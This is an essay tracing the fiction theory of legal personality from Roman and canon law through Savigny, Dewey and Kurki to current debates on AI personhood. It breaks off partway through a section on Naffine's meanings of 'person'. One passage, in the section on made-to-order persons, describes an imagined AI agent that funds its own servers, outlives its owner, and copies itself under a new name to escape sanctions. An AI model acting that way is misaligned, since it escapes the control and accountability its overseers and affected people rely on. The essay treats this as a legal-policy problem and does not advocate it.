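# The fiction theory of legal personality and the case for AI personhood

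## What is the fiction theory of legal persons, and which theories opposed it?

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or bear duties in its own name. A human being is a natural person. Any other legal person is a juristic person, such as a business corporation, a university, a charitable foundation or, in India, a temple idol. For example, if a town borrows money to build a bridge and fails to repay it, the lender can sue the town and collect from its treasury, but cannot demand a resident's savings, because the town alone owes the debt. Yet no one can observe the town apart from its officials and residents, and lawyers have argued for centuries about what the debtor is.

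The fiction theory is one of the oldest general accounts of legal personality. It holds that only human beings are persons in themselves, and that the law treats towns and corporations as if they were persons too. Its Latin label is *persona ficta*, a feigned person. German jurists argued over the theory for most of the nineteenth century. The debate later subsided, but Fleischer, in *Große Debatten im Gesellschaftsrecht*, describes an unexpected revival and finds that courts and scholars still draw on the old arguments. Some writers have also applied the theory to AI. They reason that if a corporation is a person only because lawmakers decided to treat it as one, lawmakers could decide the same about an AI system.

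### Roman rules and a pope's phrase

Roman law already had the rule about the town's debt. The jurist Ulpian stated it in the early third century, in a passage that survives in the Digest, the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. He wrote that a debt owed to a corporate body is not owed to its members, and that the members do not owe the body's debts. This holds even if all the members change. If only one member remains, that member can still sue and be sued, and the body's name survives.

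Florentinus, another jurist in the Digest, considered a similar problem that did not involve a group. If a debtor died and nobody had yet accepted his inheritance, could his creditor take a guarantor for the debt? A guarantor answers for somebody else's debt, and the debtor was dead. Florentinus allowed it because the estate, as *The Civil Law* translates it, "performs the function of a person", much as a town does. Something can perform that function without being a person, and Florentinus did not say what else the estate might be.

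Binder (1907), in *Das Problem der juristischen Persönlichkeit*, concluded that the Romans had developed a law of juristic persons but no theory of them. The English legal historian Frederic William Maitland translated the German jurist Otto von Gierke's *Political Theories of the Middle Age* (Gierke, 1900), and conceded in his introduction that no Roman text directly calls a corporate body a *persona*, let alone a *persona ficta*.

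The phrase came from the Church. Sinibaldo Fieschi, a canon (church) lawyer who became Pope Innocent IV in 1243, wrote that a college, meaning a body such as the clergy of a cathedral, "is feigned" to be one person (*cum collegium fingatur una persona*). Binder lists the practical questions behind the phrase: who should swear when a cathedral chapter had to take an oath in court, whether a corporate body could stand godparent at a baptism, and whether a bishop could excommunicate a whole city. On oaths, Innocent let one representative swear for everybody, since the law feigns them all to be one.

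Innocent answered that a city could not be excommunicated, because excommunication is a penalty for souls. He described a corporate body as a name in law and an incorporeal thing that can act only through its members. Because it has no will, he reasoned, it cannot sin, commit a crime or commit a civil wrong. As pope he forbade the excommunication of corporate bodies, but courts went on holding cities liable for wrongs. The later jurist Oldradus used the fiction to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that corporate bodies have a feigned personality, though not a true one, and that by the same feigning they have a soul, so they can do wrong and courts can punish them. Binder thought this a caricature of Innocent's argument. It is hard to say what is wrong with it, though, if the only premise is that the law feigns the person, because that premise does not settle how much a judge should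 feign.

Gierke called Innocent the father of the fiction theory and credited him with rediscovering an idea implicit in Roman law. Binder doubted the Roman foundation. He thought the canonists were asking only whether church rules written for human beings also bound bodies that lawyers had started to call persons, not what makes anything a person. In canon-law journals, *Innozenz IV., Vater der Fiktionstheorie?* (1952) questioned Innocent's paternity in its title, and *Innocent IV and the Element of Fiction in Juristic Personalities* (1962) returned to the subject. Binder's distinction seems right. Innocent supplied the formula and drew one major conclusion from it, that a mindless thing does no wrong, but he gave no general account of why human beings should be the only true persons in private law.

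### Savigny's argument

Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the leading German scholar of Roman law in his day, supplied that account in 1840, in the second volume of his *System of Modern Roman Law*. Binder quotes him as saying that every legal relation connects one person with another, so a lawyer has to ask who can be a party to one. Savigny answered from the moral premise that all law exists for the sake of the moral freedom inherent in each individual human being. He concluded that the original concept of a person must coincide with the concept of a human being, and that all individual human beings, and only they, are capable of rights.

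The word "original" matters because the law that states make can depart from this starting point in either direction. It can withhold capacity from some human beings, as Roman law did with slaves, or extend it to something that is not human. In the latter case lawyers artificially assume a subject, which Savigny called a juristic person.

He limited the extension to property, which for him included debts and claims as well as things owned. Only human beings can marry or be parents. Even a town is a juristic person only in that it owns its treasury and owes money for its bridge. Its powers of self-government belong to public law, which the theory does not cover.

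The fiction theory also has to explain how a corporation can act, since an artificial subject cannot know, intend or decide anything. Savigny compared the corporation to a child with a guardian. A small child who inherits a house cannot sign a lease, but the guardian can sign it, and the child becomes the landlord. Human beings must act for a corporation in the same way. Maitland pointed out how carefully Savigny avoided calling the directors the corporation's agents. Appointing an agent is already an act, and if a corporation could do that by itself, there would be no clear reason why it could not do other things by itself. Opponents of AI personhood have since taken up Savigny's requirement that human beings act for the corporation.

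It follows that the corporation gains property through its guardians' acts, and that if it takes the benefit of a contract, it must also take the burden. It may have to give back an unjust enrichment. It cannot be guilty of anything, so punishing it is absurd, although the state may dissolve a harmful corporation as an administrative measure. A corporation can also outlive its last member.

This argument has two weaknesses. The premise about moral freedom explains well enough why every human being should have legal capacity, but it is less clear why only human beings should have it. Binder, who admired Savigny as a philosopher, admitted that this step looks hasty, though he thought more lay behind it. The comparison with guardianship also fits badly, because a child, unlike a fictitious person, has interests of her own and will one day be able to ask what her guardian did with her property.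 Maitland reports that people mocking the theory complained that it filled the legal world with hopeless idiots and their state-appointed keepers. Courts also could not keep applying the rule that companies are incapable of wrongdoing once railway collisions were killing people.

### Whose fiction, and what kind?

The fiction theory, which concerns what a corporation is, is easily confused with the concession theory, which holds that a juristic person exists only by grant of the state. Historically, the fiction theory led to the concession theory, because if a corporation is a pretence, somebody must have the authority to pretend. The medieval jurist Lucas de Penna counted sixty-seven prerogatives of the emperor, and the fifty-ninth was that he alone may feign what is not so in truth. Savigny also required an authoritative act of the state to create a corporation. Maitland noticed how convenient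 this was for princes. An artificial person has no natural rights to assert against its maker, and where Roman law prevailed, a group that could not get corporate form had little to fall back on except co-ownership and partnership, neither of which suits a body meant to outlast its members.

Still, someone can accept the fiction theory without the concession theory, or the reverse. From 1862, British law let any seven people with a lawful purpose form a company by registering it. Maitland compared this with marriage, where the state sets the procedure but nobody supposes that it chose the couple. He expected the concession theory to die out and thought the fiction theory might die out with it. That second prediction seems too quick, because a company that seven people register can be just as fictitious as one that a king charters. And someone who believes that groups are real persons may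 still want the state to license them before they can own land.

Menzinger's *Theological or Legal Fiction?* compares two historians who understood the word "fiction" very differently. For Yan Thomas, a fiction in Roman law was a deliberate denial of the truth, in which the lawyer knew that something was false but had everyone proceed as if it were true. For example, Roman magistrates let a foreigner use a remedy reserved for citizens by instructing the judge to decide as though the foreigner were a citizen. Ernst Kantorowicz was more interested in fiction as creation. He traced it to the thirteenth-century canonists who credited the pope with a power to make something out of nothing. He insisted that the word was not necessarily an insult, since a corporate body was no worse for having been invented by jurists.

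If "fiction" means pretending, then "the town is a person" is false, and the law treats it as true. If it means making, the statement becomes true once the law makes the town a person, roughly as the rules of chess make it true that a bishop moves diagonally. Savigny's view is somewhere in between. He thought the juristic person was a human product that works perfectly well, but only an imitation of the original, the human being.

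### Three rivals

The three main rival theories developed in Germany in opposition to Savigny's. Their proponents shared his assumption that a lawyer must first settle what, if anything, a corporate name refers to. The American philosopher John Dewey later rejected that assumption.

Gierke developed the real-entity theory, building on Georg Beseler's 1843 attack on Savigny. He held that an organised group is a living person with a will of its own, which the law recognises but does not create. In his view, a group's officers are its organs, and it acts through them as a human being acts through brain, mouth and hand. He therefore thought Savigny was wrong to compare them to a guardian acting for a ward. In *Philanthropy, Law, and Associational Liberty*, Grosby draws attention to the theory's political side. Gierke contrasted fellowship, in which a group's rights and duties arise from within,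 with lordship, in which they come from a ruler.

The organ theory was most persuasive on liability for wrongdoing. In countries that had adopted Roman law, an employer was not normally liable for a wrong he had not ordered, provided he had chosen his staff with care. So if a company's directors published a libel and were treated as its servants, the victim might get nothing from the company. If they were treated as its organs, the company itself had published the libel and had to pay. The German civil code adopted the word "organ", which Maitland counted as a real victory. He added that the theory mattered less to English lawyers, because English employers were already liable for almost anything their employees did at work.

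Maitland contributed the English evidence. In a trust, some people own property on terms that oblige them to use it for others. English groups had used trusts for centuries to operate without incorporating, such as the Inns of Court where barristers trained, Lloyd's (until 1871), the Stock Exchange, the Jockey Club, and whole dissenting churches. Officially, such a group was only a number of individuals with some property and an agreement. Maitland questioned whether anyone believed this, asking whether a club's members sign over a share of the armchairs to each new member, and whether he signs it back when he resigns. If not, the club exists as something more than its individual members, and no king or parliament gave it that existence. Many groups stayed unincorporated even after 1862, and Grosby cites Maitland's explanation that they had a vague but widespread belief that incorporating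 would reduce their independence.

This is strong evidence against the concession theory, since the groups formed and lasted without a grant. It supports Gierke less, because trustees owned the clubs' property and a defender of Savigny could reply that the clubs managed very well without being persons. It is also unclear when a group has a will of its own. The 1862 Act required seven members, so a single trader would sign up six cooperative associates to form a corporation. Maitland wondered whether such a one-man company had a will distinct from the trader's. He also raised the suspicion that the group will is a metaphor, like the personality people give to ships and storms, but he had an imaginary realist reply that courts uphold this metaphor every day.

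Rudolf von Jhering instead treated individuals as the true right-holders. He defined a right as an interest that the law protects, so the true holder is whoever benefits, which in a company means the shareholders. Maitland called this general approach the bracket theory, in which the corporate name is a bracket that lawyers draw around many people to save ink and can always open. The idea was older than Jhering. Binder shows that the eighteenth-century Bavarian commentator Kreittmayr, who still used the phrase "feigned person", meant only that several people sometimes count as one through a mental abstraction.

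Joint-stock companies make the bracket theory, which treats a group's name as an abbreviation for its members, attractive. Maitland mentions that Prussia taxed a company's income and then its shareholders' dividends, but denied that it was taxing anything twice. On the bracket theory, the same people paid both times. However, the theory conflicts with Ulpian's rule that citizens do not owe what their town owes. If "the town" were merely short for "the citizens", then "the town owes a thousand" would mean that the citizens owe a thousand. Similarly, shareholders in a company with limited liability do not owe its debts, which are paid from the company's assets and not from theirs. The bracket therefore changes who owes what, which an abbreviation cannot do. Jhering could reply that the law attaches special rules to people inside a bracket, but those rules are what the theory needed to explain.

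Alois Brinz argued that property can belong *to someone* or belong *for something*, and that a corporation's assets are tied by law to a purpose and have no owner. Savigny also saw that there was no real owner, but he invented one, whereas Brinz thought lawyers should accept that there was none. Brinz's theory avoids pretending that there is an owner, and it explains why directors may not spend company money on themselves even when no particular person would be poorer. But a town is more than a fund with a purpose, because it has residents who vote, disagree and change their minds about what the money is for. A lawyer who agrees with Savigny that every legal relation connects two persons will also want to know who the debtor is when the fund owes a debt.

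### A hospital with no members

The theories are easiest to compare using a case that most of them were not designed for. A rich widow dies and leaves a house and some farmland to fund a hospital for the sick poor of her town. The foundation has no members or shareholders, and the three people on its board take no profit. If the hospital buys a winter's coal on credit, who owes the merchant the money?

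Savigny treated foundations as juristic persons alongside corporations, but based on a general purpose instead of members. When a foundation's board orders coal, it acts as a guardian would for a ward, so the foundation owes the money and the merchant can collect only from the endowment. The board could also abuse its position, for example by selling the foundation's farmland to a board member's cousin at half price. Unlike a child, the foundation will never grow up and be able to object, so someone outside has to supervise the board. Savigny gave that role to the state.

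The foundation has no fellowship that Gierke could treat as a legal person. He argued instead that the founder's will lives on in the institution and that the board serves as its organ. The foundation can then owe for the coal in its own right. But this stretches the theory, because its appeal lay in people forming a common will, and here the will came from one woman who is now dead.

Jhering treated the legal person as a bracket around the people it benefits, who in the hospital's case are the patients. This is a very good account of whom the hospital is for, and it explains better than Savigny's theory why selling the farmland cheaply is a wrong and whom it hurts. It does not help much in identifying who owes the coal merchant, because the patients did not order the coal and do not owe for it. They also cannot sell the land or release a tenant from his rent, and most of them are not yet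 ill or not yet born.

The endowment fits Brinz's theory very well, since nobody owns it, the law ties it to nursing, and the coal bill is a charge on it. But the merchant still has to name a defendant in his claim. Once he names the endowment, and it sues its tenants for rent the following month, it is doing everything that Savigny's fictitious person did. Florentinus's phrase about performing the function of a person describes it rather well.

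English lawyers could avoid the question by using a trust. Grosby, following Maitland, notes that the trust for a person had developed into a trust for a purpose. The widow could leave the house and land to three trustees for nursing the sick poor. The trustees would then own the property as individuals, the coal merchant would sue them, and they would reimburse themselves from the fund.

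## Is a legal person more than a set of rights and duties?

A court could order a hospital to pay its coal merchant without deciding what kind of thing the hospital was. It had to know whether the board had authority to buy coal, whether the merchant had delivered it, and which property he could collect from. In the twentieth century, several writers concluded from cases like this that Savigny, Gierke and their rivals had been arguing over a badly framed question.

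### Rules in place of an entity

The American law professor Wesley Hohfeld thought that a statement about a corporation was shorthand for a longer statement about human beings. In a 1909 article on shareholders' liability, he described incorporation as another way for individuals to own property and do business. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he provided terms for the longer statement by distinguishing several things that lawyers call "rights". A claim is a right that somebody else has a duty to respect. A power is an ability to change legal relations, for example by signing a contract, and an immunity is protection against someone else's power.

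Suppose a company, Smith and Co., owes White ten pounds. In Hohfeld's terms, the directors have a duty to pay White out of a certain fund, White has a power to sue and have the fund seized, and the shareholders have an immunity that protects their own savings. This partly rescues Jhering's bracket theory, because Hohfeld's version does not make the members owe anything. But although this analysis leaves out the company's name, it still has to refer to whoever is a director when the debt falls due and to whatever the fund then contains, and only the company's own rules settle those things.

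The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen applied the same analysis to human beings. *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) quotes him as saying that "man" is a concept of biology and "person" a concept of legal analysis. For Kelsen, the legal person Jane Smith is the set of rights and duties that the law attaches to the conduct of Jane Smith the woman. A company is also a personified set of norms, but its rules must first determine whose conduct counts as the company's. Savigny's theory needed the human person as an original for the corporation to imitate. If the human person is just as much a product of law, calling only the corporation a fiction makes little sense.

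A follower of Savigny could still point out that Jane's rights and duties form a unit because they all concern one living being, whereas a company's do so only because somebody wrote articles of association. Kelsen could accept that difference but would deny that it makes Jane a truer person in law than the company.

In his 1953 inaugural lecture at Oxford, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that "What is a corporation?" is a misleading question because it leads people to look for an object. Dunlop, in *Developments in English Jurisprudence*, recounts Hart's comparison of a corporation to a trick in a card game. No object called a trick is on the table apart from the cards, but "she took a trick" is easy to explain: the rules award a point for the highest card, everyone has played, and hers was highest.

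Hart wanted lawyers to treat "Smith and Co. owes White 10 pounds" in the same way, by asking under what conditions it is true. Roughly, it is true if a statute lets people form companies, some people have registered Smith and Co. under it, an authorised officer has borrowed ten pounds from White, and nobody has repaid him. Someone who knows all this and still asks what Smith and Co. *really* is has probably misunderstood how the sentence works. According to the memoir *H. L. A. Hart (1907-1992)*, Hart pointed out that Jeremy Bentham had anticipated Bertrand Russell's version of this technique by more than a century.

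Hart's method applies to existing rules. White can use it to work out whether the company owes him money, but a legislature cannot use it to decide which other things should be able to owe money. John Dewey had already written about the legislature's question.

### Dewey's test of consequences

Dewey (1926), in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, proposed that "person" in law should mean whatever the law makes it mean. It could simply name any unit that bears rights and duties, a phrase he took from Maitland, and imply nothing else about the unit. He compared the word with "dry" as applied to wine, since nobody argues that because wine is a liquid, it cannot be dry. Similarly, when common law judges called a child of unmarried parents *filius nullius*, nobody's son, they meant that he lacked the rights of a legitimate son, not that he had no father.

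Dewey thought the confusion came from a rarely noticed assumption that a thing must have some inner property before the law can treat it as a person. Savigny found this property only in human beings and so had to call the corporation a fiction, while Gierke rejected that conclusion and so had to attribute the property, a will, to groups too. The proposed property also changed over time. For Thomas Aquinas, a person was an individual substance of a rational nature. Later writers looked for a will or inborn natural rights, though the older ideas did not entirely disappear.

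Dewey also argued from history that each theory had served opposite causes. Some people called trade unions real persons to make them liable, and others did so to protect them from outside control. Opponents of unions treated them as collections of workers to obstruct collective bargaining, but the same view could shield a union's funds, because the individual workers had little for a creditor to take. The French jurist Léon Duguit denied that the state was a person and the English political theorist Ernest Barker insisted that it was, though both wanted the state to answer in court for its officials' acts. The consequences of the fiction theory were no more predictable. Dewey quoted the lawyer Arthur Machen's remark that anyone who can imagine that a corporation is a person can also imagine that it has a mind, much as Oldradus had imagined one with a soul.

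This makes it hard to believe that anyone can deduce a corporation's rights from a theory of what it is. The theories may still have had some effect, and Dewey himself believed they had sometimes got in the way of sensible decisions.

One objection is that if a legal person needs no inner property, the law could make persons of trees, tables or molecules. Dewey replied that things can be defined by their consequences instead of their essences. He took this method from Charles Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, who held that our conception of a thing is our conception of its practical effects. Trees and molecules do affect society, but they would "continue to behave exactly as they do" whatever rights or duties the law gave them. A court order will not keep a tree's roots out of a drain, but a company that has to pay for smoke damage may well fit a filter. Dewey concluded that facts determine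 which things act differently, or have different consequences, depending on their rights and duties. Whether to call all of them "persons" is then a matter of words.

On Dewey's view, then, a legislature can usefully grant personhood only to something that behaves differently when it has rights and duties, and people could investigate whether an AI system does. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, Kurki (2019) imagines an AI that owns property, trades in stock and considers insider dealing. It compares the likely profit with the risk and size of a fine, so a large enough fine would deter it, whether or not it feels anything. A program that trades in exactly the same way until its owner rewrites it is more like the tree, because it is the owner who responds to the law.

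However, Dewey's test does not settle whose behaviour has to change. A newborn baby who inherits a house does not act differently, but her guardian and would-be buyers do. If changes in other people's behaviour are enough, a tree with a guardian also passes, because loggers will leave it standing. If they are not enough, the baby fails. Dewey's phrase "or have different consequences" allows either reading. His test is therefore most useful for duties, which are pointless unless someone or something can respond to them, and least useful for rights that exist to protect the holder.

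### Five American cases

In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the United States Supreme Court ruled on New Hampshire's rewriting of the college's royal charter to bring it under state control. Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as an artificial being that exists only in contemplation of law. He held that the charter was a contract, which the federal Constitution forbade the state to impair. The college therefore won even though Marshall's description of a corporation seemed to favor the state, since the law can presumably change what it creates.

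*Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) arose because California let other landowners deduct mortgages from the taxable value of their property but denied the deduction to railroads. The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War, guarantees every "person" the equal protection of the laws. Before the argument, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the justices all thought this covered corporations and did not want to hear argument on the question. He gave no reasons, and the written opinion decided the case on a narrower point about the taxation of fences. In the lower court, Justice Stephen Field had treated the company as an association of its shareholders and reasoned that a burden on its property was a burden on theirs, but the railroad gained a constitutional right without the Supreme Court stating any theory. Dewey found it ironic that judges in this line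 of decisions called corporations artificial yet gave them the natural rights of individuals.

The Court used both pictures in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). A grand jury investigating a suspected tobacco monopoly had ordered Edwin Hale, an officer of one of the companies, to hand over a large number of documents. The Court refused the company the privilege against self-incrimination because a corporation is a creature of the state, and the state may ask how it has used its powers. But it held that the company was protected against unreasonable searches because a corporation is an association of individuals. If the Court had relied on the association picture throughout, it would have been natural to ask why individuals who each had the privilege lost it together. The justices also worried that the privilege would make antitrust law very hard to enforce, and this practical concern seems to explain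 the result better than either picture.

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), a nonprofit corporation wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the presidential primaries. The majority struck down the federal ban on corporations' independent election spending. It described corporations as associations of citizens, but it also relied on the public's interest in hearing speech, whoever pays for it. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, returned to Marshall's description of the corporation as an artificial being and added that corporations have no consciences, beliefs or desires.

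Four years later, in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), family-owned companies objected on religious grounds to insuring their employees for certain contraceptives. They relied on a statute protecting a "person's" exercise of religion. The majority held that the companies could claim this right because rights given to a corporation protect the people behind it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that owners incorporate to separate themselves from the business and its debts, and she asked why the separation should hold only when it suits them. Dewey had similarly complained in 1926 that corporations had "had it both ways".

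These cases support Dewey's main claim fairly well. Courts used the artificial-being picture both to save Dartmouth's charter and to deny Hale's company its privilege. The association picture is a less convincing example because it favoured the corporation in all these cases, and the opposite result comes from Dewey's example of trade unions. A picture may make some results easier to justify, even if it does not determine them.

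### Kurki's bundle

Nobody in these cases doubted that a corporation could own land or sue. The argument was over further rights. Kurki notes that companies elsewhere are legal persons without America's peculiar doctrine of constitutional personhood. This fits his bundle theory, on which legal personhood consists of many separate incidents, somewhat as ownership does.

Even a baby has the passive incidents. The law protects her life, liberty and body, and nobody can own her. She can own property and benefit from contracts made in her name. Somebody can sue on her behalf, a court can recognise her as the victim of a crime, and she can receive compensation for harm. She acquires the active incidents later. These are the competence to manage all this without a representative, for example by making her own contracts, and responsibility for her own crimes and civil wrongs. Most natural persons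 and corporations have nearly all the incidents that apply to them, but no single one is essential.

Kurki developed the theory against what he calls the Orthodox View, that anything which holds a legal right or duty, or has the capacity to, is a legal person. He objects that slaves in the American South had some legal protection, could appeal against criminal convictions, and were held responsible for their crimes, yet lawyers classify them as property, not persons. Animals are in a similar position if laws against cruelty give them rights. The Orthodox View also does not easily account for gradual change, such as married women's progress towards full legal status. To show the problem with defining personhood as a mere capacity for rights, Kurki imagines a woman who can own property and make contracts, but whom anyone may kill without legal consequences. It would be odd to say that she has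 everything a legal person needs.

A defender of the Orthodox View could answer that slaves were legal persons with very few rights, or could deny that cruelty laws give animals any rights. Kurki also mentions Raffael Fasel's proposal to require a fundamental right instead of just any right, which would keep the view simple and avoid some of the counterexamples. Kurki's own theory has no sharp boundary, which he accepts as a drawback. For AI the drawback is probably worth accepting, because people then have to say which incidents they mean. If a Robot Welfare Act banned cruelty to household robots, Kurki allows in his 2019 chapter that the robots might have a right, provided they matter morally for their own sake. That would not make them persons, and their owners could still sell them.

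Kurki sorts the reasons for giving incidents to an AI into three contexts, which call for different parts of the bundle:

- **Ultimate value.** If an AI has moral status, the law might protect it from destruction or from being owned. It could then be a purely passive person, like a baby.
- **Responsibility.** If an AI causes harm, the law might hold it liable. It would need property of its own before it could pay compensation.
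- **Commerce.** If an AI buys and sells, it might need the competence to make contracts and own what it buys. A bank's trading program has neither, since it trades in the bank's name with the bank's money.

The theory also directly answers Kelsen. Kurki calls the set of rights and duties a *legal platform* and reserves "legal person" for the entity that has the status. If Mary sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., she gets a second platform to act through, but Kurki denies that this creates a second person. His view conflicts with the usual treatment of a company as a separate legal person, but it answers Maitland's puzzle about the one-man company because the trader is the only person involved.

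### Made-to-order persons

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto divide the bundle further in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They define personhood as an *addressable* bundle of obligations, including both what the entity owes others and what others owe it. "Addressable" means that people can identify the entity, communicate with it and make it face consequences. A society could therefore make an AI subject to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it make contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

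Their main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They compare it to a ship, which a court can arrest and sell to pay a claim when the owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Another legal person might need rights rather than duties. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, in recognition of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people. In their imagined AI case, a family comes to feel similarly about a system modelled on its late matriarch.

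The comparison with the ship is useful, but an AI agent, unlike a ship, can copy itself and continue operating under a new name. To address this, Leibo and colleagues suggest compulsory registration, with the companies that run the underlying models refusing service to unregistered or sanctioned agents. That might work, but registration and refusal of service would then provide much of the control, and a state could impose both without calling the agent a person. Leibo and colleagues reply that simply requiring a human sponsor for each agent fails when the sponsor dies or disappears. The authorities could presumably switch the agent off at that point, though this would be a poor option if other people had come to depend on it.

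They are also more radical than Kurki, because they treat every kind of personhood, moral as well as legal, as a status that a community confers. This is plausible for corporations but much harder to accept for human beings, because it seems to imply that a community that denies its slaves personhood makes no mistake about them. Dewey's argument does not require this claim, since he was only defining the word "person" for use in law.

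### Sophia's citizenship

In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a humanlike robot built by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Citizenship is different from legal personhood, though news reports often treat this as the first time a state made a robot a person. A foreign tourist is a legal person but not a citizen, and a company is a legal person even though it can't vote.

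Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia had no obvious incidents of legal personhood attached. Kurki calls its legal implications extremely unclear and quotes the journalist Robert David Hart, who presumed that Sophia was not paid for its work and had not consented to its makers' continual changes to it. Hart also asked what would happen if Sophia committed a crime, wanted to marry or applied for asylum. Kurki concludes that, absent evidence to the contrary, the grant was only a marketing stunt.

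Even the Orthodox View, which requires only one right or duty, gives no reason to disagree until somebody identifies one. Kurki's other example at least involves a statute. Virginia gives small delivery robots on its pavements "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", and the philosopher David Gunkel reads this as a real grant of rights. Kurki suspects that the wording is only shorthand for applying pedestrian traffic rules to the machines, since the statute also refers to the rights of bicycles. If a driver crushed one of the robots, the compensation would presumably go to its owner.

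## May lawmakers make an AI a legal person?

Neither Saudi Arabia nor Virginia seems to have made a robot a legal person, but a legislature that drafted its statute more carefully might succeed. The fiction theory suggests a simple argument that it could:

1. A legal person is whatever the law treats as one.
2. The law has treated things without minds as legal persons.
3. Nothing about AI systems rules out the same treatment.
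4. So whether to make an AI a legal person is a policy choice.

The claim that a legal person is whatever the law treats as one has limits. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales, whom Kurki quotes, hold that an AI becomes a legal person as soon as a head of state, legislature or court decides that it is one, whatever the AI is like. Kurki calls this the Anything-Goes View and objects that a legislature could declare a sip of coffee he took to be a legal person, but it is hard to say what that would change. He thinks that a legal person must at least have interests, so that things can go well or badly for it, and that it needs some capacity for rational action to make its own contracts or be held responsible for its own wrongs.

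Gunkel and Wales could reply that if the law is whatever the authorised body enacts, that body can make a rock a legal person by passing an act. Kurki accepts that such an act could be valid, but thinks scholars still have to explain what it does. If it appoints priests to state the rock's will, an outsider may say that it only gives powers to the priests. This disagreement matters less to a legislature than it seems to, because the same priests can go to court and the same quarry has to stop work on either description. The coffee example shows only that lawmakers need something that lasts long enough to identify, and that somebody or something has to be able to exercise its rights.

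"Lawmakers" here mostly means legislatures. *AI as Legal Persons*, by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, argues that courts are unlikely to recognise an AI as a person without a statute. It relies on Nadia Banteka's study of how American courts decide whether an artificial entity is a person. Judges most often cited a basis in statute (45%), followed by the right to sue and be sued (15%). Citing the right to sue is circular, because personhood is supposed to provide that right.

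### Ships, idols and rivers

Admiralty courts let people, such as an unpaid crew, sue a ship by name. The owner must then defend the ship or risk losing it, so the owner acts for the ship and the claimants benefit. Solum (1992) mentions in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* that a court can even find the ship "guilty".

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, deny that this makes the ship a person. The United States government has also brought cases against 422 casks of wine and, in 1941, a consignment of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness. Naming the object gives the court power over it, whoever the owner turns out to be. American law has sometimes gone further. In *The China* (1868), the Supreme Court held a ship liable for a collision that was the fault of a pilot whom New York law required it to take on, although the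 Court later held that a shipowner is not personally liable for such a pilot's mistakes. But a ship that can be held liable still cannot own its cargo or sue anyone, so on Kurki's bundle theory it has very few incidents of personhood and is a rather weak precedent.

Hindu idols are a better example because they own property. When a worshipper gives land to a deity, Indian courts treat the idol as the owner, and a human manager called a shebait looks after the land. In *Mullick v. Mullick* (1925), members of a Calcutta family disagreed about whether one of them could take the family idol to his own house during his turn to conduct the worship. The Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for British India, held that the idol was a juristic entity with its own interest in where it stayed. It ordered that a disinterested person represent the idol in the case.

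Alexander and colleagues see decisions like this as rearranging the caretakers' rights and duties. That describes most of the effects, and the people who benefit are the family and other worshippers. But the court wanted a separate representative because the managers' interests might conflict with the idol's. The hospital foundation had the same problem because its board could sell farmland cheaply to a cousin.

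In its 2019 Ayodhya judgment, *M Siddiq v Mahant Suresh Das*, the Supreme Court of India accepted a Hindu deity as a juristic person but refused to treat land as one. Hindus and Muslims both claimed a site where a mob had destroyed a sixteenth-century mosque in 1992, and which many Hindus believe to be the birthplace of the god Ram. A retired judge had sued in 1989 on behalf of the deity and the birthplace itself. The court reasoned that personality protects the pious purpose of an endowment, which the idol embodies, and that making the land a person on the basis of one group's faith would defeat everyone else's claims to own it. It still awarded the site for a temple and gave the Muslim side five acres elsewhere. Neither the idol nor the land is conscious, so consciousness cannot explain why the court treated them differently. The effect on other people does, which is good evidence that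 granting personality is a policy choice.

The New Zealand Act that made the Whanganui River a legal person calls it Te Awa Tupua and describes it as a living whole with physical and spiritual elements. Two people act for it, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and one by the government. The Act benefits the tribes because it protects the river without requiring anyone to own it as a whole, since such ownership would conflict with their beliefs. Alexander and colleagues say that the legal person is really an organisation of human beings with duties concerning the river. Kurki distinguishes between giving personhood to a natural object directly and creating a separate legal person to protect it, but he thinks the two could work much the same in practice.

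In March 2017 the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons and appointed state and central government officials as their guardians. The ruling was meant to benefit the people who live and worship along the rivers. The state government objected that the rivers also flow through other states, and asked whether its officials would have to pay if flood victims sued. The Supreme Court stayed the ruling that July. An AI with a guardian but no money would raise the same question of whether the guardian would have to pay.

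The main objection to using the ship, the idol and the river as precedents for AI is that human beings act for them and human beings benefit. This fits Savigny's requirement that human beings act for any juristic person. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, adds that a corporation is made up of human beings, so people can ultimately trace its decisions to somebody, whereas even an AI's makers may be unable to explain what it did. Alexander and colleagues point out that nobody wants to marry a river or free it from bondage, and that rivers do not ask for marriage or freedom.

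The reply is that this past practice does not show a legal limit. Courts gave idols human representatives because an idol cannot read a letter or instruct a lawyer. If an AI can do these things, that reason for requiring a human no longer applies. Another reason still does, because a court can question, fine or imprison a human representative. This gives a legislature reason to be careful about what it grants, but it can weigh that reason against others.

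### Which kind of person?

Whether an AI system could receive the same treatment depends partly on what lawyers mean by "person". Naffine (2003), in *Who are Law's Persons?*, distinguishes three meanings that lawyers often conflate.

The purely formal person, which she calls the Cheshire Cat, is only a capacity to have rights or duties. *Law's Entities* (Grear, 2013) quotes the jurist David Derham's comparison with the number one, which arithmetic needs even though it doesn't have to be one apple or one orange. An AI fits this type as easily as a company does.

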